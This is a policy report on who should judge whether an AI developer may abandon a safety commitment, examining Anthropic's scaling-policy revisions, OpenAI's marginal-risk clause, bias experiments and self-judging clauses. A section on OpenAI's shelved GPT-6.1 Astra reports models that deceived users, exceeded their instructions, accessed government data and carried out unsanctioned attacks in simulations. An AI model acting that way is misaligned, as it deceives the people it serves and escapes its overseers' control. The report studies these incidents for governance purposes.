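# Who should judge whether an AI developer may abandon a safety commitment

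## What it means to abandon a safety commitment, and what has to be judged

A safety framework is a document that sets out which dangers an AI developer tests its models for, what safeguards it will apply and who decides. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, counts eleven other companies that had adopted something similar by March 2026. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on the idea.

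Frameworks contain safety commitments, which are public statements that a developer will or will not do something under stated conditions, in order to limit risk. Developers sometimes want to abandon a commitment because a rival has released a comparable model without the promised safeguard, or because the safeguard has proved harder to build than expected. Whether such a reason is good enough is a matter of judgement, and the arbiter is the person or body who makes the final decision. Anthropic has so far been the arbiter for its own policy.

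### How an if-then commitment works

The central commitment is a conditional promise that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model or trains a stronger one. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025), one such ability was significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For a model with this ability, Anthropic required safeguards it called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These had to protect against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), mainly theft by non-state attackers.

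Staff tested each new model, and unless they could show that it fell short of the threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it. The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the final determination and shared it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The LTBT's trustees hold no company stock and elect a majority of the board. If the safeguards were not ready, the two officers could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, Anthropic would take the model out of service or delete its weights. It would also take the step outsiders cared about most and pause the training of any model of equal or greater capability until the security standard was in place.

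### Five ways out

The crudest way for a developer to abandon a safety commitment is to release a model that the commitment prohibits releasing, while leaving the text unchanged. Anyone who knows the text and the facts can see that the developer broke the commitment.

A developer may instead use an exception written into the text. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning is a marginal-risk argument, the claim that a developer's own model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose it. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The exception had grown over time. Williams and Freund trace it to a 2023 clause for an "extreme emergency",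 such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

Reinterpretation changes what people take the text to require without changing the text. Under version 2.2, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive made the final decision on what the policy meant wherever it was unintentionally ambiguous. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who advised on the policy at Anthropic, describes confusion inside the company about what the ASL-3 security standard required in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some people believed it meant that even sophisticated technical staff with authorised access could not steal the weights, while others thought it required much less.

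A developer can also amend a commitment before it binds. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the scope of the security standard. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's refusals) was more likely than theft to cause this. That reasoning may well be sound, but the company still loosened the standard shortly before or after first applying it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that when the publication Obsolete asked about the dropped promise on tests, a spokesperson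 objected to the idea that Anthropic could update the policy at any time and pointed to its defined process for changes.

Open withdrawal means announcing that the promise no longer holds, and why. It can overlap with amendment. Anthropic's change of February 2026 was arguably both, since the company gave up its commitment to pause before any model had required a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises that change at length but still thinks withdrawing a commitment openly is better than breaching it silently later, and especially better than quietly editing the policy just before a release. That seems right, if only because nobody can hold a developer to account for a change they don't know about.

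### How Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause

In the 2023 text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or to hold back new ones, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. Version 2.2 still described the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model "capable of causing catastrophic harm" until Anthropic had safeguards that kept the risk at an acceptable level.

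Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." They now include security strong enough to resist most state-backed thieves, which readers had understood the old policy to require at the next level up. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it already had. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it is going ahead. A short appendix contains some promises that depend on what competitors do.

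The main reason the policy gives is a collective action problem. The risk that matters to society is the total from all developers. If one developer paused while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moves, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added three difficulties. First, capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either, and an extensive laboratory trial had left the matter unclear. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited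 a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the strictest of its own security levels "currently not possible".

Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gives as a further reason that the promise was damaging the measurements it depended on. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Declaring a threshold crossed would have required the company to slow down or pause, perhaps for years, with little public benefit that he could see. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result.

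Anthropic did not justify the revision by saying that a rival had released a model. It wrote that the situation it feared, of pausing alone while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen. Karnofsky says the revision corrects design flaws and was not prompted by high present risk or a new discovery about regulation. He argues that keeping the pledge until the company needed the exception would have left staff working to two incompatible plans. He also expects that invoking the exception in today's climate would have alarmed no one, and would have taught other developers that they could scrap such commitments once they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund reach a similar view because they think that keeping the pledge and then using the exception would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. They prefer open withdrawal, though they also think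 it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely.

### The dispute over reliance

The angriest criticism was that people had relied on the pledge. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to drop them. Another commenter, aysja, wrote that the change broke a meaningful promise that many people were relying on and "making career decisions on the basis of".

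Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of risk management to change dramatically and would never have agreed that only the details would change. He guessed there was some truth in the claims about reliance, but he was surprised at how little he had seen "in the way of tangible specifics" about who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it. He had mostly seen one quotation, from the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who disputed critics' reading of it.

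In that quotation, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Hubinger told a sceptic that the conditions under which Anthropic committed to pausing were "very clear" and that the sceptic must not have read the policy. Hubinger later defended this by saying he had described the conditions as written, without claiming that they would stay the same. Habryka answered that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

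The evidence that Anthropic's people gave firm assurances is fairly strong. It includes Habryka's testimony and a concession from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes. Thomas wrote that much of the first version's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had "presented a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than made sense, and that this merited criticism. Karnofsky himself holds Anthropic responsible for the impression that the pledge was binding.

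There is less evidence of what people did because they relied on those assurances. Habryka recalls a common conversation in which people argued for beating China to powerful AI and dismissed the risk that China would steal the models, saying Anthropic had committed to preventing it. He names none of them, and aysja named no one who had based a career decision on the pledge. Unsurprisingly, nobody was keeping a register. An arbiter that wanted to give weight to reliance would have to collect the evidence by inviting employees, investors and others to come forward.

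### Who proposed the change and who approved it

Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them "in consultation with" the LTBT. The push for the new version came from Karnofsky, who reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer and began it in February 2025. Thomas recalls that staff could join discussions of something like it as early as January 2025. On 1 April 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that the board had approved the new version only "very recently", citing a confirmation he had received.

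The rule entitled the trustees to give advice on the change but not to stop it, and Anthropic did not mention them in its announcement. Karnofsky calls the year of work "very long and effortful" and rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its commitments at any time. The effort was no doubt real, but all of it took place within Anthropic's own procedures, and nobody outside the company had to agree.

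In *We're Not Ready* (2023), an essay supporting such policies, Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through that marriage. An outside arbiter weighing the case for dropping the pledge would therefore want to hear it from someone else too. His interest does not show that his arguments are wrong, and Habryka, a severe critic of the company, credits him with having been clear and consistent about the policy over the years.

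### Four questions for an arbiter

People who argued about Anthropic's abandonment of its old safety policy in February 2026 were often answering different questions. Habryka thought the policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also that Anthropic should be held accountable for breaking a promise. These views are compatible because whether to drop a commitment and what should follow from dropping it are separate questions. An arbiter may have to settle four such questions.

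Determining what the commitment required takes a close reading of the text and some knowledge of how the developer has applied it. The confusion over insiders and ASL-3 security shows how much the answer can matter.

Whether circumstances have changed as the developer claims is a factual question, often about a rival, and the facts are hard to get. Karnofsky concedes that it is very hard for Anthropic to know the state of its competitors' safeguards, or even the capabilities of their models when those models are still in training or internal use.

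The arbiter has to predict whether dropping the commitment would lower or raise risk. The marginal-risk argument is relevant here, but it can be true of each developer individually and still mislead, because if every developer acts on it, the total danger grows even though no single developer's share looks large. The arbiter must also consider the effect on other developers. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will treat its withdrawal as an excuse to weaken their own.

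An arbiter also has to decide what conditions, if any, to attach to permission. Karnofsky recounts that when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first proposed policies of this kind in 2023, it suggested that a developer invoking an exception should tell its employees, its board and state authorities plainly that its scaling was no longer safe. An arbiter could attach conditions like that, set a date on which the permission lapses, or require some redress for people who relied on the promise.

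An arbiter can err by letting a developer drop a commitment it should have kept (wrongful permission) or by holding a developer to one it should have dropped (wrongful refusal). Critics of Anthropic mostly fear wrongful permission, while Karnofsky's case for version 3.0 is largely about the harm of wrongful refusal.

### Four tests of an arbiter, and three kinds of power

The first question about an arbiter is whether it is independent, meaning that it does not stand to gain or lose by its answer. Anthropic sets out a version of this requirement for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals also may not have close personal relationships with anyone there, and their income and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work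 with them.

Expertise is the ability to weigh the evidence, including evidence from tests that may mislead. Expertise is hard to combine with independence. Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees move in the same social circles as the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review the company.

Speed means reaching a verdict while it can still affect the decision.

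An arbiter is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it judges, or of another party with a stake, such as a government that wants its national champion to win. An arbiter that is independent when appointed may be captured three years later, so independence is not the same as resistance to capture. That resistance depends on who appoints the arbiter, who pays it, who can remove it and who can rewrite its powers.

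The arbiter's power matters as much as its qualities. An adviser gives an opinion that the developer may ignore. A veto holder can stop the decision. A later reviewer examines the decision after it has taken effect, and can only criticise, punish or shape the next one. Version 3.0 includes all three roles. The LTBT gives advice on changes to the policy. When a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Risk Report needs the explicit approval of both the board and the LTBT, which gives the trustees a veto. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. Oddly, the board can abolish the trustees' veto after merely consulting them.

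### A test case

This report uses one imagined case to compare arbiters. A developer has promised not to release any model above a certain threshold of dangerous capability until a named safeguard passes an outside test. It has such a model ready, but the safeguard won't be ready for its test for another two months. A rival now releases a comparable model without any such safeguard, and the developer wants to release its own in ten days. It argues that the danger already exists, and that it would lose customers and influence to a less careful company by waiting. Some of its evidence is confidential.

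All four questions come up at once. The arbiter has to read the promise to see whether a rival's release can trigger an exception and whether an interim safeguard would satisfy the promise. It has to find out whether the rival's model is comparable and lacks the protection. The best information may be in the developer's confidential file or with the rival, which has no duty to help. The arbiter also has to estimate how much danger a second unprotected model would add to that from the first. Then it has to refuse permission, grant it, or choose something in between, such as allowing release to a small group of vetted customers until the test is done.

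Ten days leaves very little time for review. Anthropic asks the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within thirty days of receiving one, so a reviewer who took that long would finish nearly three weeks after the release. If permission is wrongly refused, the developer loses about fifty days of sales and standing, and the public loses whatever good the model would have done in that time. If permission is wrongly granted, people who want to misuse the model have those fifty days to try, and a later verdict cannot undo what they learned.

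## Whether a developer can judge its own excuse fairly

In the ten-day case, the developer is the fastest available judge. Its staff already have the confidential file and understand the safeguard, so they could rule the same afternoon. But they work for the company that stands to lose fifty days of sales if they reject the excuse.

### The case against judging oneself

The rule that no one should be judge in their own cause is very old in law. James Madison gave two reasons for it in *Federalist* No. 10 (1787). A person's interest would bias their judgement, which can happen even if they are honest, and it might well corrupt their integrity.

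Applied to an AI developer, the argument needs five premises:

- The developer gains if it accepts its own excuse and loses if it rejects it.
- People with a stake of that kind tend to judge in its favour, whether or not they mean to.
- The evidence is unclear enough for this tendency to change the verdict.
- If the verdict is wrong, much of the harm falls on people outside the company.
- Some other arbiter has a smaller stake and can judge well enough, soon enough.

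If all five hold, the other arbiter should decide.

Few people would dispute that the developer has a stake in the outcome. How unclear the evidence is depends partly on how the developer worded the commitment. A promise to wait until a safeguard passes a named test leaves less room for wishful reading than a promise to keep risk "acceptable", so a developer that writes precise commitments needs an independent judge less. But precision is hard to achieve. Anthropic's biology tests were inconclusive, and a reader who badly wanted a particular answer could have found support for it in the results.

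The premise that another suitable arbiter exists is the one most likely to fail. If every candidate knows too little, acts too slowly or has its own stake in the outcome, there is still good reason to distrust the developer's verdict, but nobody suitable to judge in its place.

### What the developer has in its favour

The developer's staff built the model, ran the tests and know how well the interim safeguards work. An outsider sees mostly what the company chooses to show, so even an outside judgment depends on the developer's knowledge. That knowledge is a real advantage, but the developer can share much of it with an outside judge. Courts likewise rely on well-informed witnesses but don't usually let them decide the case. The developer may also know little more than anyone else about one of the central facts, the state of the rival's model and its safeguards.

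The developer's speed is harder for an outside judge to match. A company can approve a release in a day, and it can halt one just as quickly without having to persuade anybody, which matters if a danger turns up late. When the excuse is good, each day of delay while an outsider learns the subject does some harm.

The third advantage is that the developer bears the blame if the release goes badly. It will face lawsuits and lose customers, so it has reason to take care. Wrongful-death suits against major AI companies have multiplied, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of AI companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. An outside arbiter could be too cautious, because people would blame it for permitting a disaster but hardly anyone would notice the good that a blocked model might have done.

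Blame deters a company only when someone can trace the harm to its model and the company can pay for it. A developer makes the marginal-risk argument when a rival's model would help an attacker just as much, and in that case investigators may never learn which model the attacker used. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so a catastrophe that costs ten times its value threatens it no more than one that costs just enough to bankrupt it.

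Even if the developer knows more, acts faster and fears blame, it should be the judge only if those advantages outweigh its bias. Whether they do is a matter of degree that can't be settled on principle alone.

### Breaking a promise and paying for it

In law and economics, the theory of efficient breach is that some promises ought to be broken. Suppose a manufacturer agrees to sell a machine for $100 to a buyer who values it at $120. Before delivery, another buyer offers $180. If the manufacturer takes the better offer and pays the first buyer $20, the first buyer is as well off as if the sale had gone ahead. The manufacturer ends up with $160 instead of $100, and the machine goes to the buyer who values it more.

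The reasoning is that a promise exists to give the other side something of value, and that money can replace that value. If keeping the promise would cost more than it is worth, breaking it and compensating the other side in full benefits someone and harms nobody.

The theory also gives a reason to let people judge their own excuses. Because the manufacturer has to pay the buyer's whole loss, it has a strong incentive to estimate that loss correctly, and it will break the promise only when it gains more than the buyer loses. Nobody needs to approve the decision beforehand, and a court needs to step in only if the two sides disagree about the amount (courts also excuse some promises without payment when circumstances change enough).

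A developer might likewise reason that waiting two months for the safeguard would cost it and its customers a great deal, so it should release now and compensate anyone who relied on the promise. Compensation could work for an investor or for an employee who took a job because of the pledge, although the developer would be tempted to underestimate what it owed them.

It can't work for the people the safeguard was meant to protect, the strangers who would suffer if somebody used the model to make a weapon. They have no contract with the developer, nobody can list them in advance, and money cannot make up for their deaths. Suppose an early release is worth 20 to the developer and its customers and imposes an expected harm of 100 on strangers. The developer would wait if it had to pay for the harm, but if it pays nothing, it will release the model and leave the world 80 worse off, even if its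 calculations are correct.

The argument for self-judgement therefore fails here even if the developer is unbiased, because its costs no longer match everyone's costs. Compulsory insurance could close the gap, but only up to the sum insured.

### The motorcycle case

Whether a stake distorts honest judgement is an empirical matter. Psychologists call such distortion self-serving bias, and the best-known experiments on it in legal disputes are by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and several colleagues. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes the 1993 version. Eighty undergraduates and eighty law students read a file from a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. The file was ambiguous. No witness had seen the collision itself, the driver had been drinking earlier in the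 day, and the claim for pain and suffering looked inflated.

The researchers assigned each student at random to be the plaintiff or the defendant, and both sides read the same pages. Before negotiating, the students guessed what a judge had awarded and named the settlement that a neutral third party would think fair. On average, the plaintiffs guessed an award $14,527 higher than the defendants did and named a fair settlement $17,709 higher. The judge had awarded $30,560. Students also remembered more of the arguments that favoured their own side. Pairs whose estimates were further apart were more likely to end without a deal.

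A 1995 experiment tested whether the bias was causing the deadlock. Landeo (2014) explains in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* that some students learned which side they were on before reading the file, while others read it and made their estimates first, then learned their side just before negotiating. The students who knew their side from the start showed more bias and settled less often. Autor (2006) writes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* that the design was based on the hypothesis that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they have already made.

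If a developer's staff start studying a rival's model only after their company has decided it wants to release its own, they are like the students who knew their side. Staff who had routinely assessed the rival's model before anyone asked for an exception would be somewhat better placed to judge fairly.

A later replication supports the direction of the effect more than its size, which may be smaller than the original experiment suggested. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. People again settled less often when they knew their role before reading, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still regard the replication as successful, partly because bias in how people weighed the legal arguments explained all of the difference they found.

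### Whether people can correct for it

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tried to remove the bias. They gave the same lawsuit to 49 pairs of MBA students and asked 23 of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before making their estimates. In those pairs, plaintiffs predicted an award $4,676 higher than defendants did, compared with $21,783 higher in the other 26 pairs. One of the 23 pairs that listed weaknesses (4%) failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26 (35%).

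Simply telling people about the bias had no effect in the team's earlier work. Disputants who heard about it expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Training a developer's executives to recognise conflicts of interest would probably not help much either.

Writing out the case against oneself takes little effort, and a developer could require it before ruling on any exception. But the remedy has worked less well in later research. Stark and Milyavsky gave an updated version of the lawsuit to 468 law students at twelve schools, this time playing the lawyers. Listing the weaknesses in their case reduced the bias in their predictions of the award but not in their views of what would be fair. That is discouraging, because deciding whether an excuse is good enough resembles judging fairness at least as much as it resembles predicting an award. Stark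 and Milyavsky also cite a study of practising lawyers with real cases, in which a similar instruction failed to curb overconfidence. Its researchers suggested that people with more invested in the outcome may be harder to correct.

### What students can show about companies

This evidence applies only indirectly to AI developers. By Autor's account, $10,000 in the lawsuit was worth $1 to the students in the 1995 experiment, and those in the 1997 experiment were playing for grades. Higher stakes might make people more careful or more biased, but research on real litigation offers little reassurance. Stark and Milyavsky cite a 2008 study of about 2,000 California civil trials, in which 61% of plaintiffs rejected a settlement offer that was better than the result they got at trial. Only 24% of defendants made the equivalent mistake, but it cost them $1.14 million on average. Lawyers' years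 of experience made no difference.

Some students who listed weaknesses may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Stark and Milyavsky removed a sentence from the original instructions because they thought it might be too suggestive.

A company could judge its own case more or less fairly than a student did. It has specialists who can object, but they all work for the company and often own its stock. Each student also faced an opponent arguing the other side, whereas a developer ruling on its own excuse may hear from no opponent.

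A field study comes closer to the developer's problem. Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang surveyed teachers' unions and school boards about which other districts they considered comparable for setting pay, and found that each side chose comparisons that favored it. The negotiators were professionals with real contracts at stake. Autor cautions that they might have answered strategically, and that this was not an experiment. Still, a developer that says a rival has released a "comparable" model makes the same sort of choice.

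None of this work shows how often a company would wrongly excuse itself, because the researchers measured only how far apart two sides were. It is reasonable to infer that honest staff at an AI developer would lean towards accepting its excuses, but how far they would lean is unknown.

### Counting the errors

A simple model shows how much the answer depends on the things nobody has measured. For any arbiter,

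Expected loss = q·a·H + (1 − q)·b·C + D

Here q is the chance that the excuse is bad. The arbiter accepts a bad excuse with probability a (the rate of wrongful permission), and each such mistake causes a loss of H. It rejects a good excuse with probability b (the rate of wrongful refusal), and each such mistake causes a loss of C. D is the loss from the time the arbiter takes.

Suppose that 60% of excuses are bad (q = 0.6), H = 100 and C = 20. Suppose also that the developer accepts 70% of bad excuses and rejects 5% of good ones, while an outsider accepts 20% of bad excuses and rejects 30% of good ones. These invented figures make the outsider strict but also prone to rejecting good excuses.

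| | Developer | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from wrongful permission | 0.6 × 0.7 × 100 = 42 | 0.6 × 0.2 × 100 = 12 |
| Loss from wrongful refusal | 0.4 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 2.4 |
| Expected loss before delay | 42.4 | 14.4 |

The outsider wrongly refuses six times as many good excuses as the developer, but it is still much the better judge because the mistakes it avoids do more harm. On these figures, delay could add another 28 units to the outsider's total before it matched the developer's. In the ten-day case, a wrongful refusal loses about fifty days, so if fifty days are worth 20 units, each day is worth 0.4. A reviewer who took thirty days would finish twenty days after the planned release and add 8 units, bringing the outsider's total to 22.4. That overstates the loss, since delaying a release that should never have happened does no harm.

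The developer becomes the better judge if wrongful permission does little enough harm. Its extra wrongful permissions do 0.3 × H of harm and the outsider's extra wrongful refusals do 2, so before counting delay the two are equal when H is about 6.7. The result is not very sensitive to q. With the original harm values, the outsider is the better judge as long as more than about one excuse in eleven is bad.

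The choice of judge therefore depends heavily on H, which is what the marginal-risk argument is about. If a rival's release really has made the danger unavoidable, a second release adds little harm, so H is small and the developer might as well decide for itself. But someone has to estimate H first. If the developer does, it is in effect choosing its own judge, using the number it has most reason to underestimate.

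The model also shows why a developer might sincerely believe it is the better judge. Suppose the developer would bear only 5 of the 100 units of harm from a wrongful permission, but all 20 from a wrongful refusal. Counting only its own losses, it expects to lose 2.5 units if it decides and 3 if the outsider does. It would therefore prefer to decide, correctly judging that this serves its own interests.

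The choice of arbiter may also change q, because a developer that expects a strict outsider to judge its requests will bring fewer weak excuses than one that judges its own.

### Four companies and their pause pledges

The most prominent recent evidence that developers go easy on themselves is the *AI Safety Index* of July 2026. Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies using 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert graded only the areas they knew, with no fixed weights. The institute averaged the grades, and Anthropic's C+ was the highest.

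The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" when their models approached danger thresholds. Some cited conditions that depended on competitors. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The institute was still urging four of the nine companies, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, to publish a full framework. Of the five that had one, four had weakened or voided their pledges. The fifth, xAI, had thresholds that the institute called effectively non-binding because no procedure connected them to release decisions.

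The finding counts companies, not commitments, so it doesn't show how often developers abandon promises. It also doesn't establish that the excuses were bad, because it rests on the judgement of a panel whose leanings are fairly clear. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The institute recommends that Anthropic reverse its February 2026 change, whereas even Habryka thought the old policy unworkable. In the model's terms, a panel like this might make few wrongful permissions but many wrongful refusals.

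WBUR's news story *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) adds the charge that the leading companies are backing away from safety protocols "quietly," but Anthropic announced its withdrawal and explained it at length.

The Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them, sees the same tendency. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern in which commitments seem to give way when they conflict with shipping a model. A group that looks for changes and violations will find more of them than of promises kept. Its other complaint, that companies write the standards by which they are graded, is harder to dismiss. Stelling (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, calculates that a company adopting every leading practice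 its peers already use would score 51%, almost triple the median. A developer with a lenient framework seldom needs an excuse for breaking it, so a count of broken promises won't reveal the leniency.

This is decent evidence that developers who control their own commitments will loosen them when they become burdensome, but weaker evidence that doing so was wrong. A stronger argument against self-judgement may be that all four companies could make the change without first convincing an outsider that the reason was good. Several AI leaders have since said they would support a slowdown if their competitors joined in, but the institute notes that their proposals don't settle what would trigger a pause or who would adjudicate.

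### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them first.

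The best evidence that a developer can judge its own excuse fairly is OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1, because the company had a great deal to lose and still ruled against itself after looking at its own test results. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the decision came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Against the likely charge that it was a publicity stunt, he points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models and that OpenAI would have known that. OpenAI had also recently paused development of other models over similar concerns.

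It is evidence about a slightly different question, though. OpenAI was applying its own bar to its own model, not asking to be let off a promise because of something a rival had done. The fault it found would also bother customers, because the agent deceived its user and exceeded its instructions, so much of the damage would come back to OpenAI. An honest, obedient model that will help a stranger make a weapon mostly harms people who never bought it. A developer is likely to judge the deceptive agent better, because it would bear more of the harm itself. One refusal is also compatible with a high rate of wrongful permission, since even the invented developer in the model, which accepts 70% of bad excuses, rejects the other 30%.

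Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right call, but he finds it "incredibly worrying that OpenAI is the one making this call at all." Part of his complaint is specific to OpenAI. The company had repeatedly failed to contain its models internally, and it seemingly took weeks to tell officials after its agents accessed Australian government medical data. The UK's AI Security Institute had also just reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

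Jackson's broader point would hold even if OpenAI had a spotless record. The financial incentive to have the best model returns with every release, and OpenAI's restraint gives Anthropic an opening and Google, Meta and SpaceXAI a reason to hurry. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether companies may release them. This doesn't show that a government would judge well, but without that power, a good decision depends on a company's continued willingness to make it.

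A reader replied beneath the article that only OpenAI can decide not to release the model, because OpenAI created it. This argument has some merit, but Jackson's proposal would not remove that power. OpenAI could still shelve any model it liked, even if a government could refuse permission for a release.

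## Self-judging clauses: promises whose maker decides when they lapse

A self-judging clause lets the party bound by a promise decide whether the condition for escaping it has been met. An AI developer can write one into a safety commitment. States have often used such clauses in treaties to keep the right to decide when their security overrides what they agreed.

Suppose a developer promises to hold a model back until a safeguard passes a test, unless a rival's model scores above 80% on a named test of dangerous knowledge. This exception is objective, because anyone with access to the rival's model can run the knowledge test and check whether the developer was right to use the exception. If the developer instead writes that it can release early when it considers a rival's model comparably dangerous, the clause is self-judging, because the developer's opinion decides whether the exception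 applies even if outsiders disagree.

An unlimited right to amend constrains a developer even less than a self-judging clause does. To use a self-judging clause, the developer must hold some belief about the world, and critics can accuse it of not holding that belief or of having no reasons for it. Amending the policy requires no such belief. Most frameworks also include a right to amend, so a company that can't honestly satisfy its own clause can rewrite it.

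Small differences in wording can determine who judges. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the United States relied on a treaty exception for measures "necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The International Court of Justice contrasted this wording with that of a trade agreement, which covers whatever a state "considers necessary". Since the treaty lacked the word "considers", the court decided for itself what was necessary, and it rejected the United States' argument.

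### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model with High biological capability could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat, while one with Critical capability could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

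OpenAI's "Marginal risk" section allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires in one area of capability in response to a rival's actions. The section sets one trigger and four conditions for doing so.

| Part of the clause | How OpenAI words it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must be able to "rigorously confirm" it | The abilities of a released model, but only some of its safeguards |
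| Lowering safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm | "we assess" | The reasoning, if OpenAI publishes it |
| OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change | As a plain fact | Whether it made a statement |
| OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's | As a plain fact | Partly, by trying to misuse both models |
| OpenAI shares information to validate that comparison | As a plain fact | Whether it published anything |

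Only the condition about overall risk has classic self-judging wording. A court reading the clause like a treaty might well decide for itself whether the other conditions were met. But OpenAI gives no court or other outsider that role, so in practice OpenAI judges every part of the clause.

The requirement to remain more protective than the rival is weak when the rival is careless. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and the rival's stop 10%. OpenAI could let its own fall to 15% and still meet the condition. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguards would meet it. The condition does prevent a spiral in which each company undercuts the last. The remaining limit is OpenAI's own assessment of whether the overall risk would rise "meaningfully", a word it doesn't define. OpenAI also doesn't set a date for restoring the safeguards or promise to restore them if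 the rival improves.

Outsiders may also struggle to tell how much the safeguards have been weakened. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, calls the High standard "super vague" and says it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

Fortune (2025) reported that under the clause, OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk. The report omits some of the conditions but is right about the practical effect, since OpenAI can't release a model that lacks the required safeguards, and lowering the requirement makes the release possible.

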